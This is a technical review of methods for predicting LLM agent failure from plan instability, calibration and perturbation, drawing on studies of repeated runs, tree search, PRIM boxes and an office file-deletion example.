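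The study used Monte Carlo tree search to save model calls. Each branch of the tree adds one change to the prompt, and the program samples five actions from the model at each new setting. It scores each change by how much "undesirability" rises. The study tried three measures of this. Two are based on how varied the five actions are, and the third is based on how badly they work out in the simulator. The program returns more often to higher-scoring branches but continues to explore others.

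The study used three small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) and Qwen 3 (8 billion). In the larger entropy-guided searches, Llama gave three or more different actions at 61% of the settings visited, Dolphin at 53% and Qwen at 24%. Searches limited to about 60 settings found similar shares. Chakraborty and colleagues treat this as evidence of efficiency, but 60 settings picked at random should also have roughly the same share as the full set. A later version of the paper adds a more informative comparison, with random search.

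The trees do show which changes matter in a particular situation. When another car was merging close by, Qwen's answers were split between moving left and slowing down, and they varied more without position or speed data. When Qwen's car was already in the right-hand lane, it slowed down at every setting. Changes could also cancel out. In one of Llama's trees, removing the worked examples under the cautious style made the answers vary widely, but shuffling the details as well made all five agree.

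Chakraborty and colleagues then used the stored trees to estimate, during a drive, whether to trust the model. The system finds the stored situation whose description is most similar to the current one and looks up how varied the model's actions were at five of its steadiest settings. If they varied a lot, it predicts that the model will now give three or more different actions. The lookup needs no further answers from the planner, so it is much cheaper than planning a task twelve times. For the trees built with entropy, the AUROC was:

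| Model | Larger search | About 60 settings, up to 7 changes | About 60 settings, up to 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Dolphin | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The results for Qwen are promising, but Llama's range from worse than guessing to very good. Llama was unstable at 82% to 91% of the moments tested, and the published percentages imply only about 33 moments, so each of its AUROCs is based on just three to six stable moments. All of these figures measure how well the trees predict whether the model is inconsistent, not whether it crashes.

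The lookup depends on finding a stored situation that is really similar. The study stored only 20 situations per model and matched them by embeddings. An embedding may change very little when a critical detail changes, as Shahriyar and colleagues found with payees. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried the search on a robot moving through a crowd and on a lunar lander, but they describe that work as preliminary. Each environment needed its own hand-written prompt generator.

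An office agent could use the same approach. The operator would build trees for common requests in advance, and the agent would look up the closest one before acting. However, tree search keeps returning to settings that cause trouble, so running PRIM on its log would overstate how often the agent fails under ordinary conditions. The operator should therefore measure the density of any box on a separate, evenly spread set of runs.

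### Signposts and triggers

Some conditions only become visible after a plan has started. Adaptive planning therefore adds signposts, which are conditions to monitor, and triggers, which are the values that prompt a change of plan.

In the Colorado study's simulations, the model tracked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, it introduced the next water-saving or supply measure from a prepared list. Bloom later ran one strategy with two different trigger values in the same simulated future. With the more aggressive trigger, the measures began earlier and Lake Mead stayed above 1,000 feet.

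For the shared drive, the vulnerability analysis suggests what to monitor:

| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Documents found during the task | A file mentions retention or a legal hold | Stop moving files and ask the manager |
| Use of the old files | A colleague opens one after the clean-up starts | Leave that folder alone and ask its owner |
| Free space in the archive | Less than the next folder needs | Pause before looking for another way to free space |

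The first trigger is useful even if the manager has said that no policy applies, because the manager could be wrong. These signposts are examples, and an operator would have to test how often they interrupt the work unnecessarily.

Robust decision making also distinguishes two kinds of preparation. A shaping action, such as adding the office's retention policy to the agent's standing instructions, makes the dangerous condition less likely. A hedging action makes the plan work better if the condition occurs anyway. For example, the agent could move files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them, though the move would free space immediately only if the folder were on another drive.

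### When a box misleads

With few runs, the boxes can be close to random. Arzamasov and Böhm explain this by looking at the slices that PRIM removes. If each cut removes a share α of the remaining runs, then after j cuts the next slice contains

n = α(1 − α)ʲN

of the original N runs. If the true share of deletions in that slice is μ, the standard error of the measured share is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). With 200 runs and α = 0.1, the first slice has 20 runs, and after ten cuts the next one has about seven. For a true share of 30%, the standard error grows from 10 to 17 percentage points, so the algorithm could easily cut in the wrong place.

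To remedy this, they train a second model, a random forest, on the existing runs and use its predictions to label many new combinations of conditions. PRIM then works on this larger set. In tests on an electrical-grid simulation and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. The mathematical argument for the approach assumes that identical inputs always give the same result, which is not true of most agents, though the paper also includes experiments with noise.

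Torres Lahoz and colleagues recommend placing extra runs near the edges of a box. This would help with conditions that vary by degree, such as the time left before a deadline. If the agent starts deleting files when the deadline is less than about four days away, ten more runs with deadlines three to five days away would help locate the edge more than ten runs with a deadline a month away.

Searching many boxes also turns up some that look good by chance. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 180 possible boxes with two conditions each. If none of the conditions has any effect and the log again contains 60 deletions in 200 runs, each box holds about 50 runs, and chance alone would on average produce roughly two boxes with a density of 0.44 or more. In a log of 20 runs with six deletions, each box would hold only about five runs, and chance would on average produce two or three boxes with a density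 of 0.80 or more. A density of 0.90 is therefore strong evidence in the first log and weak evidence in the second. The safest check is to choose the box from one set of runs and measure its density on new ones.

A box found for one model may not apply to another. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varied one difficulty at a time. When a small to moderate part of the map had hidden structure, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped sharply, while Gemini 3 Pro held up better and improved at intermediate levels. The type of task matters too, since Xu and colleagues found that agents' main weakness differed between their two benchmarks. A box also allows only one continuous range for each condition, so if an agent fails at both very short and very long deadlines, describing the failures takes two boxes.

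PRIM, like a robustness metric, cannot account for a condition that nobody thought to vary. An agent might delete files more readily when a senior manager asks, but the operator won't discover this if every run uses the same sender. Automated search can help find variants of a known condition. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searches for new names for the symbols in planning problems and finds some that make even strong planners fail.

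Xu and colleagues found that agents' sensitivity depended more on where information changed than on how it changed, so it is sensible to start by varying something in every place where the agent gets information. The operator should also read the runs that don't fit the box. In the shared-drive log, these are the 15 deletions outside the box and the five runs inside it that deleted nothing. Some will be sampling noise, but if several share a detail that nobody varied on purpose, the operator should vary it in the next set of runs.

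## Testing whether unstable plans fail more often

Instability is a useful warning only if tasks with unstable plans fail more often than tasks with stable ones. An operator can check this on past tasks with known correct outcomes.

### How to run the test

Suppose the office has 200 past requests and a record of the correct result for each. For each request, the operator restores the files to their original state, has the agent plan ten times, and calculates an instability score such as entropy. The operator then carries out the most common plan in a safe copy of the drive and grades the result. After grading all 200 results, the operator calculates the instability score's AUROC for predicting failure.

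The number of failures limits the precision of this test. If 40 of the 200 requests fail, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.10. If only ten fail, the margin is about 0.19.

The grade should depend on the outcome alone, because grading the tool calls can create a false link between instability and failure, as in Yagubyan's study. Differences in wording can create the same false link. If a grader treats "26" and "26.00" as different answers, the agent looks unstable and one of its correct answers is marked wrong. In Mehta's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.5% when the grader accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it, but 43.6% when the grader required an exact match.

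The operator should also check that repeated runs can vary. Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of Mehta's runs, because the service partly ignored the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. After Mehta changed a second sampling setting, the model averaged 3.2 different action sequences per question. A low temperature can also hide instability without preventing failures. On a subset of 20 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the same actions at a temperature of 0 and averaged 1.7 sequences at 0.7, but its accuracy was 85% at both.

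Task difficulty is harder to account for. Hard tasks may cause agents both to vary more and to fail more, in which case instability only identifies hard tasks. That would still be useful, because a hard task is a good reason to defer, but there may be ways to identify one that take less computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a task, before the agent starts. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, which is within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent as it works. Generating ten plans per task is worthwhile only if they add information to such an estimate, so the operator should also compare stable and unstable tasks of similar difficulty.

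To test whether rewording the request helps predict failure, the operator needs equal numbers of runs with the original request and with reworded versions. If instability across the reworded runs predicts failure with no higher AUROC than instability across the original runs, rewording adds no predictive value.

### Mehta's study of repeated runs

Mehta gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. The agents could search, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Each search covered ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. Each model attempted every question ten times with identical input, which made 8,000 runs. Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the ten runs contained at most two different action sequences, and inconsistent if they contained four or more.

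| Model | Overall accuracy | Average action sequences | Accuracy, consistent questions | Accuracy, inconsistent questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

All four models did much better on consistent questions. The AUROCs are less impressive, and probably a little too high because Mehta reports the measure that worked best for each model on the same data. That measure was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the others. Claude's 0.62 is based on only 33 wrong majority answers, so its margin of error is about 0.11 and the signal may be little better than guessing. At the best threshold, the signal flagged 64% of Claude's failures,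 but only 24% of the flagged questions were failures, compared with about 17% of all questions.

Mehta also asked three of the models, after each run, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On 100 questions with five runs each, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Consistency across runs | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

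Stated confidence was nearly useless here, and combining it with consistency did not help. If each model got about 20 of the 100 questions wrong, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 0.14, so the difference for Claude could be due to chance.

### What remains after controlling for difficulty

Mehta estimated the difficulty of each question from the average accuracy of all four models and divided the questions into three groups. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones:

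| Model | All questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

Much of the original gap therefore came from difficulty. The negative values for hard questions are probably a scoring artifact, because comparing the answers more leniently turned all four into gains of 9 to 16 points. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5, −0.16 for Llama and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a lack of variation, since Claude answered most questions consistently and correctly.

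This control may be too strict. Each model's own results count towards a question's difficulty, so adjusting for difficulty also removes part of any real link between that model's instability and its errors. Estimating difficulty from the other three models' results would be fairer. Even so, only Gemini's link remains strong after the adjustment, and an operator should not assume that instability indicates much beyond task difficulty.

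### Voting and deferring

An operator with several runs could act on the majority answer or act only when all the runs agree. Mehta simulated both with three runs:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Only when all three agree | Acted-on share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55% |
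| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 65% |

Voting added 0 to 2 points, compared with 5 to 17 in earlier work on single answers with step-by-step reasoning. Mehta argues that the gain was smaller because an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, affects everything the agent does afterwards, so several runs can end in the same error.

Requiring agreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but these gains came from answering fewer questions. Mehta's figures imply that Claude would defer 38 of every 100 questions, and that a single run would have got about 27 of those right and 11 wrong.

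Gemini is the exception, with a gain of only 1.2 points. Mehta points to its stable errors (repeated wrong answers), but measured by action sequence, these made up 9% of questions for both Gemini and GPT-5, and GPT-5 gained 8.5 points. The likelier reason is that Gemini often reached the same wrong answer through different actions. It was right 86.5% of the time when its ten runs contained at most two distinct action sequences (61% of questions), but only 73.4% of the time when three of its answers agreed. For this model, comparing actions was more informative than comparing answers. This is encouraging for a signal based on plans, although it comes from a single model and the two comparisons used different numbers of runs.

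Mehta only resampled, without perturbing anything, so these results do not show whether sensitivity to perturbation predicts failure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their tools could only read text. Mehta also ran the four models on 50 software tasks and found the same consistency ranking, but did not record which tasks each model solved. The evidence linking instability to failure therefore comes only from the question-answering runs.

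### Instability in single answers

A second resampling study, *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in models that were not acting as agents. It gave four models 130 prompts and sampled five answers per prompt from each model. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The majority answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%) when all five answers agreed, and in 61 of 99 (61.6%) when they did not.

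The AUROC was 0.96 for the constraint prompts, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.66 for multiple choice. The 0.96 is misleading because the "answer" that Arana and colleagues compared across runs of the constraint prompts was whether the text met the constraint. The signal therefore already used the check that decided whether the output was correct, and an agent in an office usually has no such check.

Nearly all of the stable errors, those identical in all five samples, also came from the other two task types. The reported accuracies imply 30 errors on constraint prompts and 71 on the rest. An AUROC of 0.96 on the constraint prompts is possible only if at most two of the 30 errors were stable, so at least 38 of the other 71, more than half, must have been stable. The study did not control for difficulty either, so the gap between 9.5% and 61.6% probably overstates how much instability adds to the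 risk of error.

### Longer tasks

Agents that work across many applications have more opportunities to go wrong. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed logs from the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. The tasks took about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 65% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results.

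For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. The list excluded runs from the same family of models as the one under study, so that a model's own habits could not define the standard. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either. Lee then measured how much adherence varied over the three runs:

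| Outcome of the three runs | Combinations | Standard deviation of adherence | Share with nearly constant adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 | 0.086 | 33.0% |
| All failed | 1,485 | 0.099 | 25.4% |
| Mixed | 515 | 0.109 | 23.1% |

Variation was highest on tasks that a model sometimes solves. This fits the idea that agents become unstable near the limit of their ability, but the differences are small, and tasks far beyond that limit look almost as stable as easy ones. Because so many of these tasks were too hard, stability was a weak predictor of success. If the shares in the last column applied to every combination, about 26% of the runs in the steady group would have succeeded, compared with 24% of all runs. However, adherence is an indirect measure, because two runs can use different wrong tools and have the same adherence, and it ignores the order and arguments of the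 calls.

Lee also compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which eliminates differences in difficulty. Successful runs had slightly higher adherence, by 0.06 on average. The gap was not detectable in the first half of the run and became clear only near the end. A call to a tool outside the list also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it.

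Lee interprets this as gradual drift that causes failure. The causation could partly run the other way, because an agent already in trouble may try unusual tools. In either case, such failures would be hard to predict from the opening steps. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about research agents. Across 15 combinations of models and benchmarks, it tested stated confidence, token probabilities and consistency, and found that uncertainty measured partway through a run was of limited use for predicting failure. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so uncertainty midway did not mean that the run would fail.

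These findings may not apply to an agent that compares plans before it acts. Mehta and Lee both compared finished runs, in which each action depended on what the agent had found so far. Neither study tested whether differences between proposed plans predict failure. Twelve plans written in advance might all contain the same sensible steps, even if the runs that follow from them diverge.

An expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, shows both inconsistent and consistent failure. Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. Repeating the task would warn an operator about Qwen, but Doubao's steady results would look reassuring to anyone who could not see the scores.

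### Stable errors

Stable errors made up 5.5% to 10% of the questions in Mehta's study, depending on the model. As a share of each model's errors, the figures differ much more:

| Model | Wrong majority answers | Stable errors | Stable share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 18 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 18 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44 | 11 | 25% |

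Claude made the fewest errors, but it repeated most of them. Llama made more, and three quarters of them came with at least some variation. An operator who switched from Llama to Claude would see fewer failures, but an instability check would miss a larger share of them.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors in answers to factual questions. They counted a model's default answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

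They then tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores largely follow from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations did better, reaching 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Adding the activations of a second model given the same answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93.

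The second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests also asking a model from another developer to plan the shared-drive task. If the first model always plans to delete the files and the second always plans to archive them, the operator learns of a disagreement that resampling the first model would not reveal.

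### Errors that several models share

A second model does not always help. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real medical cases, mostly in orthopaedics and nearly all with X-rays or other images. The systems included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 responses against what had happened to each patient, 19 other physicians reviewed the grades, and only 47 responses passed.

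All seven systems failed 11 of the cases, often for the same reason. Every system missed the second fracture on one hip image. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. In one case with no image, six systems recommended tests for a serious disease, although the description contained a harmless explanation. No system expressed doubt or declined to answer on any case it failed.

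The choice of questions probably explains the contrast with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. ClinEdge uses cases that doctors picked for a feature they expected to mislead systems relying on familiar patterns, so the same feature could mislead several systems at once. Multiple-choice questions also make accidental agreement more likely, because there are only a few wrong options. Overall, pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected by chance.

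Sharma and colleagues graded only one response per system and case, so they did not measure whether each system would repeat its own error. They report that some systems gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Disagreement between systems was also a useful warning in at least one case. All seven systems failed to diagnose a woman with knee pain after a fall, but those that reported a fracture disagreed about which bone had broken.

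These systems were chatbots reading medical images, so their failure rates do not apply to office agents, but office agents could also share a mistaken assumption. If most models assume that files nobody has opened for a year are safe to delete, a second model will approve the deletion for the same reason the first one proposed it. Checking the retention policy or asking the manager does not depend on that assumption.

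### Whether training narrows the outputs

Developers first train language models to predict text, then to follow instructions and give good answers. If the later training makes a model repeat one answer whether or not it is right, instability becomes a weaker predictor of failure.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed this process in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The final reasoning version kept 38% of the original model's diversity, and the version that answers directly kept 34%. Most of the reasoning version's loss came from training on worked examples written by only two other models. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, which rewards good outputs instead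 of supplying examples, kept 93% on average but were much less accurate.

Much of this narrowing is harmless or even useful to a deferral signal. On one programming benchmark, more than 90% of the lost diversity came from removing wrong outputs. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained when only correct outputs were compared, but having fewer correct variants also reduces false alarms. Narrowing is harmful when a model collapses onto a wrong answer. Karouzos and colleagues saw signs of this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where majority voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

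*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect on uncertainty estimates directly. On 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten samples from a trained assistant had the same meaning. An entropy score is zero for every question in that group, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. A score based on the probabilities of individual words still had an AUROC of 0.60.

The 40% figure overstates the problem, because agreement does no harm on questions the model answered correctly. The figure also depends on how equivalence is measured. Liu counted answers as equivalent if they shared enough word pairs, and a method based on embeddings raised the figure to 79%. In further tests, the rate varied widely between models. All samples agreed on 28.5% of questions for the assistant version of Qwen3-14B, 1.0% for the version before assistant training, 5.5% for a small Llama model, and 0.5%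 for Tulu-3, another assistant. An operator therefore cannot assume that a signal that worked for one model will work for its replacement.

The effect of reinforcement learning on diversity is less clear. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that diversity fell steadily during reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's reasoning version, however, reinforcement learning restored about 4% of the original diversity after earlier stages had removed most of it. Model size may also matter. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger instruction-trained models generally wrote less varied short stories.

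These studies measured how training affects stories and answers to trivia and mathematics questions, not an agent's plans or actions. Mehta's models had all gone through such training and still averaged 2.3 to 4.2 action sequences per question, so some variation remains after training, at least in agents that search for information.

### Variation as models and tasks grow

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures come from consistent mistakes or from random variation. They divided a model's error into two parts:

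error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how far individual runs depart from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

A software test that an agent passes with probability p makes this concrete. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the expected squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance share is therefore

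p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

The variance share is the chance that a failed test would pass if the agent tried again. Suppose one agent always passes test A and always fails test B, while another passes each test in half of its runs. Both fail half of the tests on average, but only the second agent's results on the same test vary between runs, so the variance share is 0 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

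Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, safety questions and software tasks, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The share of error due to variance was higher on questions that needed more reasoning and on tasks that needed more actions. It was also higher when a model reasoned longer than usual about the same question, although its accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that resampling should expose a larger share of failures on long tasks than on short ones.

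In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, the variance share fell with model size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that result was noisy. This helps explain why Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors persisted as models grew, since their short factual questions resemble the easy group. On such questions, a larger model makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to repeat the ones it still makes.

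The results do not transfer directly to a signal based on plans. Hägele and colleagues measured variation in outcomes, which requires knowing the right answer. An operator deciding whether to defer can only compare the plans. Plans for long tasks also vary more, simply because they have more steps. In Mehta's study, the rank correlation between the average number of steps and the number of action sequences was 0.50 to 0.74. A fixed threshold for instability would therefore flag long tasks too often and short ones too rarely, unless the operator compares tasks of similar length.

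Combining runs has limits too. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over E samples, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, but the bias did not change. They add that such averaging is often impractical for agents, because they usually cannot reset the world and try again. The office could restore a saved copy of the drive between test runs, but it could not take back an email the agent had already sent.

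## Comparing instability with calibrated confidence

Planning a task twelve times takes roughly twelve times as much compute as planning it once, so an operator should first check whether a signal that needs less compute would predict failure equally well. In Mehta's study, consistency across runs predicted failure better than the agents' own confidence ratings, but asking for a rating is only one of several alternatives to repeated planning.

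### Other sources of confidence

Rabanser and colleagues used the simplest method and asked the agent how confident it was. After each task, the agent reviewed its log for errors and ambiguities, then replied with a number from 0 to 100. On the shared drive, the operator would have to ask before the agent moves any files. The answer might then be less accurate, because the agent would not yet know what will go wrong.

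Token probabilities come almost free with the plan itself. A model writes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A common summary of a text with T tokens is the length-normalised likelihood:

likelihood = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(tokenₜ)]

This average can be high even when the agent is unsure about the one choice that matters. Suppose a plan has ten tokens. Nine are routine, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the one that selects "archive" over "delete" has a probability of 0.55. The geometric mean is still 0.93. An operator could look only at the deciding token, but if the agent first reasons in writing and concludes that it should archive, that token's probability is also likely to be near 1.

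A third option is to train a predictor on past tasks. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, built one for kitchen and tabletop robots. One network uses the internal activations of a small Llama model to estimate whether the instruction is clear and how likely the plan is to succeed. Another measures how familiar the task is. It is trained to imitate a fixed, random network on known tasks, so it imitates that network less accurately on unfamiliar ones, and a larger mismatch raises the uncertainty score. These estimates matched the robots' results more closely than those of existing methods, including several forms of stated confidence. However, none of the eight baselines repeated the planning with changed inputs, so the study does not show whether a trained predictor is a better signal than instability.

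Rabanser and colleagues argue that people who use leading models through standard interfaces can only ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, because these interfaces hide token probabilities and internal activations, and a trained predictor needs labelled data for each model. They do not discuss repeated planning, which also works through these interfaces because it requires only the text of the plans, although it takes far more computation than one extra question.

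### Turning instability into a probability

With a record of past tasks, the operator can turn instability into an estimated chance of failure. Suppose the agent's most common plan failed on 40 of the office's 200 past requests. The operator counts how many of the twelve plans differed on each request and puts similar counts into groups, or bins:

| Plans that differ from the most common one | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate | After isotonic regression |
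|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 6 | 12% | 12% |
| 3–4 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 27% |
| 5–6 | 25 | 6 | 24% | 27% |
| 7 or more | 15 | 11 | 73% | 73% |

Binning alone gives the shared-drive task, where five of the twelve plans differ, a 24% chance of failure. But tasks with three or four differing plans failed more often than tasks with five or six, which is probably an accident of small numbers. Isotonic regression removes such dips. If group i has nᵢ tasks and a failure rate of rᵢ, it finds the fitted rates gᵢ that

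minimise Σ nᵢ(gᵢ − rᵢ)², with g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ ≤ …

If a group has a lower failure rate than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the rates no longer fall. Here it merges 9 failures in 30 tasks with 6 in 25, so the estimate for the shared drive is 15 in 55, or 27% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 40%). This is well below the 42% of plans that differ.

Operators can also apply isotonic regression to individual scores, which avoids choosing the bins by hand but can follow random quirks in a small record. Platt scaling needs less data because it fits only two numbers, a and b, to the instability score s:

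P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(as + b)])

In return, it assumes that the risk follows an S-shaped curve.

None of these conversions improves the ranking much. In the table, the AUROC is 0.72 both before and after isotonic regression, counting ties between a failure and a success as half. The agent fails on eight of the 80 tasks with identical plans, and all 80 receive the same 10% estimated risk of failure. An operator who can accept only a 5% risk would have to make the agent defer on every task or find another signal.

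The conversion also applies only to conditions like those in the record. If the office starts giving the agent harder requests, the 27% will probably be too low. If the operator adds harsher paraphrases, more plans will differ on every task even though the tasks are no riskier. The operator therefore needs a new conversion for each new model or set of perturbations, and should check it on tasks not used to fit it.

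A standard check is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups tasks by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of tasks in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

An agent that is 94.5% confident on average and succeeds on 60% of its tasks has an ECE of 0.345 if all its scores fall in one group. A perfectly calibrated agent has an ECE of 0.

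### Two early tests of perturbation

Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) tried a version of the deferral signal in *CLARA*. They had a language model translate each command into a robot action 15 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples and a reshuffled list of the objects in the scene. They turned the key words of the actions into vectors and used the average distance between the vectors as the uncertainty score. For "pick a block" in a scene with a red, a yellow and a blue block, the model might choose different blocks in different runs, and the score would be high.

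The system treated a command as uncertain if its score was above the 80th percentile of scores for clear commands. Setting this threshold requires examples of clear commands but no record of failures. At this threshold, about one clear command in five would count as uncertain. For uncertain commands, the model then checked whether the robot could do the task and, if so, generated a question for the user.

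Park and colleagues tested the score on commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. These are the AUROCs for separating clear commands from ambiguous or impossible ones:

| Score | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARA | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.870 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.690 | 0.628 | 0.852 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.736 | not available | 0.867 |

Lexical similarity compares repeated answers without changing the examples or the scene. Normalised entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. CLARA's clearest advantage was on GPT-3.5, which did not provide token probabilities. Where token probabilities were available, they worked about as well as the 15 samples, and slightly better on LLaMA.

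Perturbation was also only part of the method. The prompt told the model to consider that the goal might be ambiguous, and on InstructGPT removing this phrase lowered the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.861. Removing the varied contexts lowered it to 0.852. These AUROCs measure how well the score identifies unclear commands, not how well it predicts failure, since a robot can still fail on a clear command. Another language model generated most of the commands from 105 handwritten goals, so they may be easier to classify than what people say to robots.

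In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether perturbing prompts improves calibration. They asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar, and it wrongly answered "no" with a likelihood of 92%. When they paraphrased the question four ways, it answered "yes" twice and "no" twice. SPUQ calculates confidence as the average similarity between the original answer and the answers to the altered prompts, with more weight on prompts closer to the original. In this case, confidence fell to 0.50.

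On a news summarisation task, SPUQ reduced the ECE from 0.393 with ordinary resampling to 0.214 for GPT-3, and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average reduction was also about half. Calibration improved little after about five altered prompts, so a test with twelve may use more than necessary for short answers.

Rewording alone does not explain SPUQ's lower ECE, because SPUQ could also raise the temperature, which Gao and colleagues found tended to reduce ECE on its own. They also chose the settings that gave the lowest ECE on 30 labelled examples.

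A deferral signal can also have a low ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions but repeats its answer 95% of the time on every question. If this agreement rate is used as its confidence, its ECE is 0.35. If perturbation lowers the agreement to 60% on every question, the ECE drops to 0, but right and wrong answers still get the same score. SPUQ probably did more than lower confidence uniformly, since its confidence for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with answer quality. Still, halving the ECE is weaker evidence that a signal is useful for deferral than a higher AUROC would be.

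### Confidence that ignores the answer

An operator could hardly rely on stated confidence that changed with every rewording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions, and found that most methods' scores hardly changed when the instruction was reworded. The test left each question alone and changed only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", then compared the confidence scores for answers that kept their meaning.

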